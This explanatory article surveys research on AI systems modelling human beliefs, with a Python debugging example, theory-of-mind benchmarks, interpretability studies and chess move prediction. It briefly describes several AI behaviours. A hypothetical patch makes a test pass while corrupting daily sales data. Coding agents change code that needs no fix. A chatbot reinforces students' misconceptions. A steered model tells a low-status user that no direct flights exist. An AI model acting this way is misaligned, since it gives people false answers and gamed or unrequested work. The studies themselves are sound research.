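# AI systems that model the reasoning of the humans they work with

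## Solving a problem and modelling how a person thinks about it

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, judge or behave. Designers build one into some systems, such as a tutoring program's list of the mistakes a pupil tends to make. Other systems develop one in training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal about people from human-written text, whether or not anyone intends it. A system can instead solve a problem directly, using knowledge of the problem without representing how a person would reason about it. It is an open question whether modelling a person's reasoning or solving the problem directly is harder for a machine, and the answer affects how far people can trust an AI system's account of its own work.

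### A failing test

Suppose a programmer writes code to add up a shop's sales for the month, and a test for March fails because the total is short by exactly the sales of the 31st. The programmer tells an AI assistant that the function that reads the sales file must be dropping the last line, and asks it to fix that function. But the function returns all 31 days. The error is in the loop that adds them up, which runs over `range(1, last_day)`. A Python range excludes its second number, so the loop stops at the 30th. The programmer didn't suspect the loop because they think a range includes both ends.

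An assistant that only fixes the code can ignore what the programmer thinks. It learns from the programmer's message which test is failing, and it can check everything else in the message like any other claim about the code. It runs the test, finds that the reader returns 31 rows but the loop visits only 30 days, changes `last_day` to `last_day + 1` and runs the tests again.

To represent the programmer as well, the assistant has to work out things that the code does not settle. The programmer has two mistaken beliefs, one about the reader and one about ranges. The programmer may want correct totals, or may only want the test to pass before a release. The difference matters because a change to the reader that added the sales of the 31st to those of the 30th would also make the test pass, but would corrupt the daily figures. The assistant also has to predict the programmer's reply. Someone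 who thinks a range includes its end will read `last_day + 1` as a loop that runs on to 32 March, and will probably complain that the assistant ignored the request and added a bug. Finally, the assistant has to work out how the programmer can check the fix. A printout of the days the loop visits would let them do so, whereas reading the changed line would not.

In practice, AI systems fail both at solving the problem and at understanding the person. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own. They extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer pushed back. In 27% of these the agent had misread what the developer wanted, in 12% it had misread the project, and in 18% its code was faulty. An episode could count under several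 headings, and the most common complaint, at 38%, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. The method probably overstates the share of failures to understand the developer, since an episode counts only if the developer objects in the chat. A developer who asked for a patch that didn't solve the problem, and got it, might not object.

The mix of errors is different on benchmark tasks, where no developer is present. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) finds that agents on these tasks most often misstate how existing code behaves or what their own changes will do. They misread the requirements less often, but these misreadings still account for a third of the key faulty claims, the ones the study links to defects in the finished code.

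### Four jobs of a human model

The additions the assistant had to make in the example involve four different tasks, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

| Job | What it yields in the example |
|---|---|
| Tracking beliefs | The programmer thinks the reader loses a line and that a range includes its end |
| Predicting decisions and errors | Left alone, the programmer will rewrite the reader, and the test will still fail |
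| Inferring goals | The programmer wants correct sales figures, and treats the passing test as a sign of them |
| Predicting reactions or approval | The programmer will reject `last_day + 1` unless they see which days the loop visits |

Tracking a person's beliefs means inferring them from what the person says or does. *McMining* (2025) tests language models on this task using student programs. Given a problem and a student's code, the model has to name the false belief about Python that the code exhibits, in a sentence that begins "The student believes", or answer that there is none. The last option matters because a loop that stops one iteration early could come from a student who misunderstands ranges or from a tired student who understands them well.

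An assistant can predict what a person will do without modelling their reasoning. It could notice that the programmer has rejected every patch with a `+ 1` in a loop, and so foresee the complaint without knowing the reason for it. *Mind Modeling* (2026) distinguishes ordinary user modelling, which models behaviour, from "mind modeling", which keeps explicit, revisable hypotheses about the beliefs, goals and knowledge that produce the behaviour. The difference matters when the assistant tries to change the outcome, because only a hypothesis about what the programmer believes about ranges would give it grounds to expect a printout to help.

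Goals and approval are the easiest pair to confuse. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant distinguished what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate it, such as approving of something or finding that it looks good in the time available. Their example of a human model is a program that predicts, very accurately, whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a program might well predict a yes for the patch that folds the 31st into the 30th, because the patch edits the function the programmer blamed and the test passes. Kumar and Garrabrant argued for caution about building AI on human models, but the distinction holds whether or not one accepts that argument.

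A system with an accurate picture of someone's beliefs can also use it in different ways, such as to correct those beliefs or to go along with them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment very close to the example, in which 24 students used a chatbot to find four errors planted in each of two small machine-learning programs. A separate language model inferred each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. One version of the chatbot was instructed to go along with the student's beliefs. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct them. Students using the correcting version recovered on average 49% of the performance lost to the errors, while those using the agreeable version recovered 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most students (71%) said they noticed no difference between the two versions.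 The study was small and results varied widely between students, but both versions received the same kind of belief inference, so the gap came from how they used it.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a study of a chimpanzee, Sarah. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them yields predictions.

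Earlier researchers had tested whether chimpanzees could get food placed out of their reach. Premack and Woodruff instead showed the chimpanzee Sarah films of a person struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials.

Premack and Woodruff saw that this did not settle whether Sarah represented the person's thinking. She might have worked out what she would do in that cage and picked the photograph that matched. When the person in the film is competent, solving the problem and predicting the person lead to the same photograph. So they varied the person. Sarah chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for a trainer she liked, but only twice out of eight for a man she did not like. That counts against the idea that she was only putting herself in the actor's place, though her choices may reflect what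 she wished on the man more than what she expected of him. They also filmed an adult and a four-year-old doing the same six tasks, to see whether she would expect the child to make mistakes. She chose the correct outcome five times out of six for each. But, as they recalled afterwards, children of about that age can do all six tasks, so there was no mistake for her to foresee.

The false-belief test, which developmental psychologists introduced in 1983, checks whether someone can track another person's belief separately from the facts by making that belief wrong. In the test, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The researcher then asks a child where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. A child who goes by where the chocolate is will say the drawer, while a child who keeps track of what Maxi saw will say the cupboard,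 as four- and five-year-olds often do. An assistant faces the same kind of question when the programmer thinks a bug is in the reader but it is actually in the loop. The assistant should name the loop when asked where the bug is, and the reader when asked where the programmer will look. Researchers have given language models many versions of the test, but the results are disputed.

### What "harder" can mean

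People who say that modelling a person is harder than solving the problem, or easier, may be measuring any of four things.

The most obvious measure is accuracy, but the highest possible accuracy differs between solving a problem and modelling how a person thinks about it. A fix to the loop either works or doesn't, but the programmer might reply differently on different days, so no model could predict every reply. A fair comparison measures each score against the best score possible on that task.

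The two tasks also differ in how much data about people they need. Fixing the loop requires none about the programmer, but modelling how the programmer thinks can require a history of past sessions. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding agent with a second agent that only records the user's goals and preferences and gives advice based on that record. For the test, they collected 453 real sessions, derived 15 developer profiles from them, and gave each profile a history of 20 sessions for the agents to draw on. They made the instructions deliberately vague and had a language model play the user. The pair completed 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary coding agent.

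Success here meant passing ordinary software tests, so the result makes it harder to treat the two approaches as simple rivals. Modelling the user helped the agent solve the problems because much of what it needed to know was in the user's head. The benchmark does favour this method, since its designers wrote preferences into the simulated users. In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers worked on tasks they chose themselves and accepted 86% of the second agent's suggestions in whole or in part.

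A third measure, which theorists often have in mind, is the length of the description a system has to learn. If two rules fit the training data equally well, many researchers expect training to favour the one that takes less to specify. The programmer's belief takes very little to specify, since "a range includes both its ends" is no longer than the truth, and arguably shorter. The description gets longer when it must also cover who holds which false belief and when that belief affects what they do.

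Finally, modelling the user can add computation to each answer. Zhou and colleagues and Bo and colleagues both run an extra model to infer what is in the user's mind. But more reasoning does not by itself lead a system to question what a user has told it. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but they changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. Raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased how often it correctly left the code alone from 61.5% to 65.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Telling it to reproduce the bug first, and to stop if there was nothing to fix, raised the rate to 88.5%. Gloaguen and colleagues blame training that rewards making changes. They found that some agents edited the code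 even after noticing that the bug was gone, so believing the user explains only part of the failure.

### Two opposed intuitions

The way developers train language models helps explain why informed people disagree. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human-written text, so it improves by reproducing what people write, including their mistakes. Developers then adjust the model using rewards. Tang and colleagues describe these rewards as coming either from people who compare the model's answers or from automatic checks, such as whether its code passes the tests.

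A language model that makes the kinds of mistakes people make may still be unable to predict which mistake a particular programmer is about to make. Human reasoning might seem easy to copy because it is limited and well documented. Premack and Woodruff remark that about four layers of "Mary knows that John thinks" are enough to make people uncomfortable, and programming forums contain plenty of posts from people who expected a range to include its end. Some of these human patterns evidently carry over into the models' own reasoning. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) finds that the errors of language models have a human-like profile across categories, although the effects of order are weaker and less consistent than in people.

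The opposite intuition is that predicting a person requires solving the problem and also knowing how the person will fail at it. Simulation theory, a psychological account of theory of mind, is consistent with this. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) summarises it as the view that we predict others by running our own reasoning with their beliefs and desires in place of ours. If so, a forecast requires both attempting the problem and making that substitution. The experiment by Bo and colleagues also fits this intuition, because they gave the model that inferred misconceptions the correct solutions to help it tell whether a student's belief was mistaken.

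The need to both solve a problem and model how a person thinks about it is clearest in teaching. In *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025), a language model has to lead a student from a failed test to a statement that contradicts the student's misconception, without showing the fix or relying on any programming knowledge that conflicts with what the student believes. For the programmer, the steps might be: the total is short by the sales of the 31st; the reader returned 31 rows; the last day the loop printed was the 30th; so a range that ends at 31 did not include 31. To write these steps, the model needs a correct understanding of ranges and has to keep it separate from the programmer's incorrect one.

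Yet the programmer's complaint about 32 March is easy to predict from the misunderstanding alone, because it follows directly from the premise that a range includes its end. The assistant needs to know how Python actually works only to recognise that the complaint is mistaken. So the first intuition looks stronger where a person's errors come from a single false belief that the system can identify, and weaker where the problem is too hard for the person, as when a chess player misses a threat several moves ahead. A forecaster who cannot see the threat either has little basis for predicting who will miss it.

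## How language models track what people believe

The same few sentences in Maxi's story determine both where the chocolate is and where Maxi will look for it, so the story allows a direct comparison between solving a problem and modelling a person. Language models' scores on such tests range from perfect to worse than guessing, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests.

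### What the tests ask

The simplest tests are variations on Maxi's story. A fair set also includes stories in which the character sees the object move, because otherwise a model could get every answer right by always naming the first location.

Higher-order tests ask what one person thinks another person thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is just where the cake is. The question requires four steps of tracking only if a different event determines each layer: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. You, Wang and colleagues checked the hardest questions in existing benchmarks against this standard. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, a widely used benchmark, met it. In ToMi, an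 older one, 36.2% of the second-order questions did. High scores on either benchmark are therefore weaker evidence that a model can track nested beliefs than the question labels suggest.

FANToM replaces the story with a conversation that some participants leave and later rejoin. The model has to work out what someone who missed part of the conversation believes, and which participants could answer a given question. The strictest score gives credit only if the model answers every question about a conversation correctly. This catches models that give inconsistent answers about whether someone knows a piece of information.

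*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on behaviour as well as belief. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the wording doesn't hint that the characters' knowledge matters.

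### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models passed standard false-belief tests about as often as young children do, and argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text. In response, Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories, which looked trivial to a person, made GPT-3 fail. He concluded that it had not grasped the principle behind the test. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave a wide range of theory-of-mind tests to both people and models. Their results somewhat weakened Ullman's argument because adults sometimes failed altered stories too, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. Cuzzolin judges that most researchers who have studied the question remain sceptical.

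Later tests used stories designed to be harder. ExploreToM, from 2025, generates stories and searches for the ones that models get wrong. GPT-4o scored 9% on these stories and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. Because the search selects for failure, these scores don't show how common such stories are.

Newer models have mostly overcome Ullman's objection. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 all got full marks on the classic stories. The researchers then wrote new stories, modelled on Ullman's alterations, that could not have been in the models' training data. Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 questions and zero on the other four. In one of the stories it failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude predicted that Adu would look on the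 chest, and in its reasoning it called the story "a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues marked this wrong, presumably because a flower on top of a chest is in plain view, so Adu would see at once that it had gone. The story's wording leaves some room for Claude's answer, but familiarity with the classic test could easily produce this mistake.

### Scores for recent models

In HOPTOM, a benchmark by You and colleagues, a different event settles each layer of every main question. When asked to answer straight away, GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% of first-order questions right but only 32.5% of fourth-order ones. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16.0%, and the average of four leading models fell from 73.5% to 20.0%. People also struggled in a pilot study, getting about 9% of fourth- and fifth-order questions right overall. The pilot used three stories and did not let participants reread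 them, so it is a poor basis for ranking people against models.

Models may score low because they lose track of events, rather than because they reason badly about beliefs. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. They had a language model translate each story into a list of formal actions. An ordinary program then carried out the actions and recorded the situation after each one, and the model answered from that record. With this method, the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, rose from 40.5% to 79.3% on FANToM, where people score 87.5%. On MMToM-QA, which asks about the beliefs and goals of someone moving around a home, its score rose from 69.4% to 90.9%, above the human score of 82.5%.

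Yi et al. conclude that models lose marks on these benchmarks mainly because they track events unreliably, not because they reason poorly about beliefs. That is only partly convincing, because the program's record includes which objects each person has seen and which remarks each has heard, and working out who saw what is much of the point of a false-belief test. The experiment does show that models are better at using such a record than at keeping one. You et al. found the same with a similar method. On 90 of their questions, a program got 73.1% right using records written by a model and all of them right using correct records.

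### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many current models can write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 and found that those trained to reason this way had no consistent advantage on theory-of-mind tests. OpenAI's o3 scored lower on the Hi-ToM benchmark when it reasoned more, falling from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest.

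There are two reasons to discount that fall. First, Hi-ToM includes each question twice, in different prompts, and You et al. found that the two copies have different official answers for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. Second, Gong et al. limited output to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) on the models that allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would cut a response off. Some of the apparent harm from long reasoning may therefore come from unfinished answers.

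In other tests, extended thinking improved models' scores. On HOPTOM, the four models averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions with extended thinking, three times their score without it. In the study by de Haan and colleagues, Claude without extended thinking got half marks on six of the ten altered questions that it had answered perfectly with it. De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

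Reasoning seems to help most when the question explicitly calls for tracing someone's beliefs, and much less when that need is implicit. On SimpleToM's behaviour questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 58.8% at its normal setting and 60.2% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error.

### Stating a belief and using it

GPT-5, released in 2025, correctly answered 98.5% of SimpleToM's questions about what a character knows. It correctly predicted the character's behaviour 64.4% of the time, and correctly judged whether that behaviour was reasonable 40.0% of the time. The last score is below the 50% that guessing would give, and GPT-5 tended to judge characters as if they knew facts they had no way of knowing. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when predicting the behaviour of someone who knows less.

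An older example shows how the error arises. Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep away and alert animal control, and told it to think step by step. It reasoned that helping would put the neighbour at risk of a bite, so it chose the second option. It did not consider in any of its steps whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

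Reminding a model what a character knows can correct many of its errors. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own earlier answer about the character's knowledge back into the prompt, its score on predicting the character's behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Telling it to think step by step raised the score only to 77.2%. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) found a similar effect in older models when they added a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before each event the character had missed. Accuracy rose substantially on false-belief questions and did not fall on true-belief questions.

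Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models are unable to apply what they recognise about people's beliefs, or are able to but fail to do so. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, recognised what characters in the SimpleToM test knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, which suggests that much of the ability was there. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered the model's judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so improving one use of a belief can worsen another. The gap between recognising beliefs and applying them also depends on the test. It was under nine percentage points for all three models they tried on OpenToM, which covers attitudes as well as beliefs.

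*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. In one of its tasks, five people have to fit five meetings into 16 time slots. Everyone shares their calendar, and then two of them learn that a commitment they thought they could move is fixed. Only some of the group hear about the change. The model has to write the best schedule given what a particular person believes, even if that person has not heard the news and the schedule would actually fail.

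Claude Opus 5.5 worked out every person's beliefs correctly in all of these cases, but only 68.9% of its schedules were right. When Yin and colleagues supplied the beliefs in symbolic form, its scheduling accuracy rose to 81.3%. This suggests part of the shortfall came from failing to apply beliefs it could state, and the rest from the difficulty of scheduling. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.0% on beliefs and 100% on schedules, so not all language models show this gap.

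### Working with a partner who acts

When a language model is tested on stories about what people believe, the characters never react to what the model does. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that predicting an opponent's moves in a game is a different skill from playing differently because of the prediction. If so, a model could get perfect scores on story tests and still fail to adapt to a partner.

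Yin and colleagues tested this in a simulated household, where the model sends messages and assigns jobs to others, and everything they do changes what they know. The results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, support the objection that a model can answer questions about beliefs well and still be a poor partner. Given a correct account of what a person believed, it was right 99.1% of the time about where that person would go to fetch an object. With the same help, it completed only one of 40 household tasks, and in 35 of them it never assigned a job to anyone.

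Larger models did much better. Without being given their partners' beliefs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each completed 95.0% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 92.5%. The separate questions are still useful for identifying why a model fails. Without them, someone watching Qwen3.5-9B fail might have blamed its grasp of other people's beliefs, even though supplying those beliefs made no difference. The partners in this test are simulated, though, and follow fixed rules about what they notice and remember. Another recent benchmark, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), requires models to bring about a belief in someone else by planning and acting.

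### Inside the network

A correct answer does not show whether a model tracked the character's belief or recognised a familiar kind of story. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network to tell which it was doing. A language model represents each token of the text as a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

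Their stories are very simple. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, the answer takes shape in four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors for the people and the containers hold markers of their order in the story. Carla is the second person and the cup is the second container.
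2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector for "coffee" holds copies of Carla's marker and the cup's marker, together with its own marker as the second drink. This binds the three together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their markers also reach the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the copies stored at "coffee" and bring back the marker "second drink", but not yet the word.
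4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that marker to find the second drink and fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps three and four "lookbacks". They tested the account by copying vectors from one run of the model into another. In a second story, they reversed the order of the people and containers and changed the drinks, so that the right answer was tea, the first drink in that story. They then copied the last token's vector from that run into the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as it would if the vector held the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The four-step account predicts this result. At those layers the vector holds "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

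When the story mentions that Bob can watch Carla, the model uses a further lookback, which adds information about Carla to what it attributes to Bob. Prakash and colleagues are less certain what that information consists of. The work covers very short stories that the models already answer correctly, but it is strong evidence that they use a systematic method in those cases, because memorising typical answers would not lead a model to answer "beer".

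Language models may track beliefs with a method that isn't specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues compared three tasks in Qwen2.5-14B. In the first, a character misses a change and keeps an outdated belief. In the second, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. In the third, a copied Python list goes out of date in the same way. After `b = a.copy()`, a change to the list `a` doesn't affect `b`, whereas after `b = a` the same change shows up in both.

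Sahin and colleagues measured how much each attention head contributed to telling an outdated representation from a current one. The pattern across heads was very similar for beliefs and for code, with a correlation of 0.87. They then pushed the output of 22 of the heads that mattered for beliefs in the direction that normally signals "out of date". A direction calculated from photographs changed the answers to belief questions slightly more than one calculated from beliefs, and one calculated from code had about three quarters of that effect. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, with the belief direction having 36% of the code direction's effect on code questions. These results suggest that the mechanisms overlap heavily but may not be identical.

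A separate group of heads in later layers then retrieves the answer. When Sahin and colleagues removed the "out of date" signal just before those layers, the heads shifted their attention from the object's old location to its current one. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot (2026)* describes a similar arrangement, in which the network stores beliefs and facts in the same place but retrieves them differently. People seem to differ, since one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

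Language models also get nested beliefs wrong at the retrieval step. You et al. examined Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B and found that many wrong answers correctly answered a shorter question. For example, a model asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks might answer with what Amy thinks Ben thinks. On fourth-order questions like this one, such answers made up 75% of Gemma's errors and half of Qwen's. Hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter question usually affected these answers the most, so the models had retrieved evidence for the wrong person's view.

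### What a model represents about its user

A model may also represent the person it is talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal vectors as input, to extract a Llama 2 chat model's estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. When the researchers pushed the vectors toward a different estimate, the model's answers changed. In one case, the answer went from offering direct flights to Hawaii to claiming there were none after they set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

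A 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Prakash and colleagues, applied the same approach to beliefs. It used linear probes to read what different characters in a story believed, and altering those representations changed the model's test performance. The later interventions by Prakash and by Sahin also act on characters' beliefs, not on the model's picture of its user. The difference matters for an assistant because an estimate that a programmer has a degree affects the tone and level of an explanation but doesn't show whether they think a Python range includes both its ends.

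### Belief tracking and general ability

Yin and colleagues wrote household stories and asked each model about both the facts and people's beliefs in each story. This allows the most direct comparison of how difficult the two kinds of question are. The table gives the percentage of correct entries.

| Model | Where things are | What evidence each person has had | What each person believes |
|---|---|---|---|
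| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.1 | 33.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.6 | 24.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3 | 42.3 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0 | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0 | 86.5 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

Even the smallest model correctly reported where nearly everything was, but it got only half of the beliefs right. The gap shrinks in stronger models and disappears in two of them. Belief tracking has therefore improved with general ability, but it started later than location tracking. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott et al., 2026) reports a similar trend across 41 open models, with larger models more sensitive to what a character could know. The table somewhat exaggerates the trend because Yin and colleagues turned off extended thinking in the Qwen models and left it on in the others.

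General ability does not fully explain the scores either. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 28 points on beliefs but almost matched it on facts. Claude did worst when a person had learned nothing new and their belief should have stayed the same. It got 35.7% of those entries wrong, compared with 7.6% of entries where new evidence should have changed the belief.

If models track beliefs with much the same machinery they use for outdated variables, then modelling a person in these stories mostly means keeping an extra copy of the facts for each character and leaving it unchanged when that character misses an event. This is the same kind of work as keeping one copy, but the amount grows quickly when the model also has to track what Amy thinks Ben believes. The characters in these stories hold false beliefs only because they missed an event, rather than because they reasoned badly about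 what they saw.

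## Predicting human moves and mistakes compared with solving the task

People also make mistakes about things in plain view. A chess player can see every piece on the board and still leave one undefended, and a student can read every word of an exam question and still choose the wrong answer. To predict such mistakes, a system needs some model of how people reason, as well as a record of what they have seen. Chess and exams also let researchers compare predicting people's choices with solving the task, because they can check a system's output against both the best answer and what people did.

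### Human moves in chess

Chess engines, which look for the best move, have played better than any person since at least 2005. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether engines could also predict the moves people make. The study used games from Lichess, a free chess site where player ratings average about 1500. It sorted the games into nine rating bands, from 1100 to just below 2000, and drew about 500,000 positions from each. It left out opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. It measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move the person played.

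Stockfish, the leading engine, matched between 33% and 41% of the players' moves, depending on how far ahead it searched. Leela, an engine whose neural network learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46%. Among the versions of Stockfish, the strongest were the best predictors of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Chess sites usually weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it searches, which makes it play badly but leads to different mistakes from the ones people make.

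McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, a network of the same type as Leela's, to predict the next human move. They trained a separate version for each rating band on 12 million human games. The versions reached peak accuracies of about 51% to 53%, and each did best on players rated close to the ones it had learned from. Maia also predicted blunders, mistakes that sharply reduce a player's chance of winning, better than Leela did, although both programs predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones.

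Predicting whether someone will make a mistake is a different task from predicting which move they will play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict mistakes, using 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's evaluation of the position.

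Later systems predict human moves better. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) compared several of them on the same set of blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. The systems include *Maia-2* (2024), a single network that takes the player's rating as an input, and Allie, introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024).

| System | What it learned from | Human moves matched |
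|---|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | Games the engine played against itself | 41.3% |
| Maia | Human games, one network per rating band | 50.4% |
| Maia-2 | Human games, one network for all ratings | 52.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | General text | 55.0% |
| UniMaia | Human games, added to Leela's network | 55.5% |
| Allie | Human games, read as sequences of moves | 56.4% |

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their own system, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of the moves in this set of games. They measured Allie at 55.7% on the same games, or 55.9% with search. Engines have become much stronger since 2020, but that has not made them better at predicting human moves. The Leela network in the table matched between 41% and 43% of human moves on all four general test sets that Siu and Istead used.

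### The ceiling on accuracy

Predicting human moves has a lower accuracy ceiling than solving chess puzzles, because a puzzle has a correct answer, whereas two people with the same rating may play different moves in the same position. If 55 out of 100 such players would move a knight, 30 would move a bishop and 15 would do something else, the best possible program would always predict the knight move and be right 55% of the time. An accuracy of 57.1% is therefore not directly comparable to the 93.5% of puzzles that, according to Monroe and colleagues, a Leela network solves without any search.

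The highest possible accuracy is therefore the average, over all positions, of the share of players who choose the most popular move:

ceiling = average over x of [ the largest p(move | x) ]

Here x is everything the program knows about the position and the player, and p(move | x) is the probability that such a player makes a given move.

The highest achievable prediction accuracy rises when the program has more information about the player. Without the player's rating, it has to make the same prediction for a beginner and an expert. Recent moves also help, perhaps because they reveal a player's plan. They added about three percentage points to Maia's accuracy, and Monroe and colleagues found that their system improved with up to seven earlier positions but not with more. Some of the apparent randomness within a rating band comes from stable differences between people, and *Learning to Imitate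 with Less* (2025) describes a way to learn an individual's habits from their past games.

It is unclear how close Maia-3 is to the ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, researchers would need many people's moves from the same position, and in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's data such positions came almost entirely from the beginning and end of games. The ceiling may well be lower in the middle of the game. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), which used a much simpler method, found that accuracy dropped around the 50th half-move (one player's turn).

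Siu and Istead also found that stronger players are more predictable. A low score for predicting beginners may therefore mean that beginners vary more, and doesn't show that their reasoning is harder to represent.

### Data, computation and size

The ceiling makes it hard to tell whether predicting human moves *accurately* is harder than finding good moves. Chess gives clearer evidence on the other three measures of difficulty: how much data about people a system needs, how much computation it uses per answer, and how long a description it has to learn.

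Predicting an ordinary player's moves takes less computation than playing well. Maia chooses a move in one pass through its network, whereas engines get much of their strength from searching through possible continuations. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search even a little, its accuracy fell by five to ten points. But in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, searching made Allie better at predicting players rated 2300 and above, as one would expect if strong players' moves depend on threats that a program can find only by looking ahead.

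Predicting human moves and solving the task need similar amounts of data, but human data is harder to get. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million games, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg say is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. Leela can generate its own games, but Maia needs games played by people. Lichess users were playing over a million games a day by 2020. Few other activities leave such a full record of people's decisions. For example, there is no comparable record of programmers misunderstanding Python ranges.

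A system that can already solve the problem seems to need less human data. UniMaia leaves an existing Leela network unchanged and trains an added branch that shifts its choices toward those of a player described in words. Siu and Istead trained it on about 67 million moves, and it predicted human moves better than Maia-2, which was trained on 9.15 billion. It took more computing power to train than Maia-2, partly because it includes a language model with three billion parameters. When imitating players rated far below those in its training data, it chose moves that were too strong, which Siu and Istead think is probably due to the Leela network.

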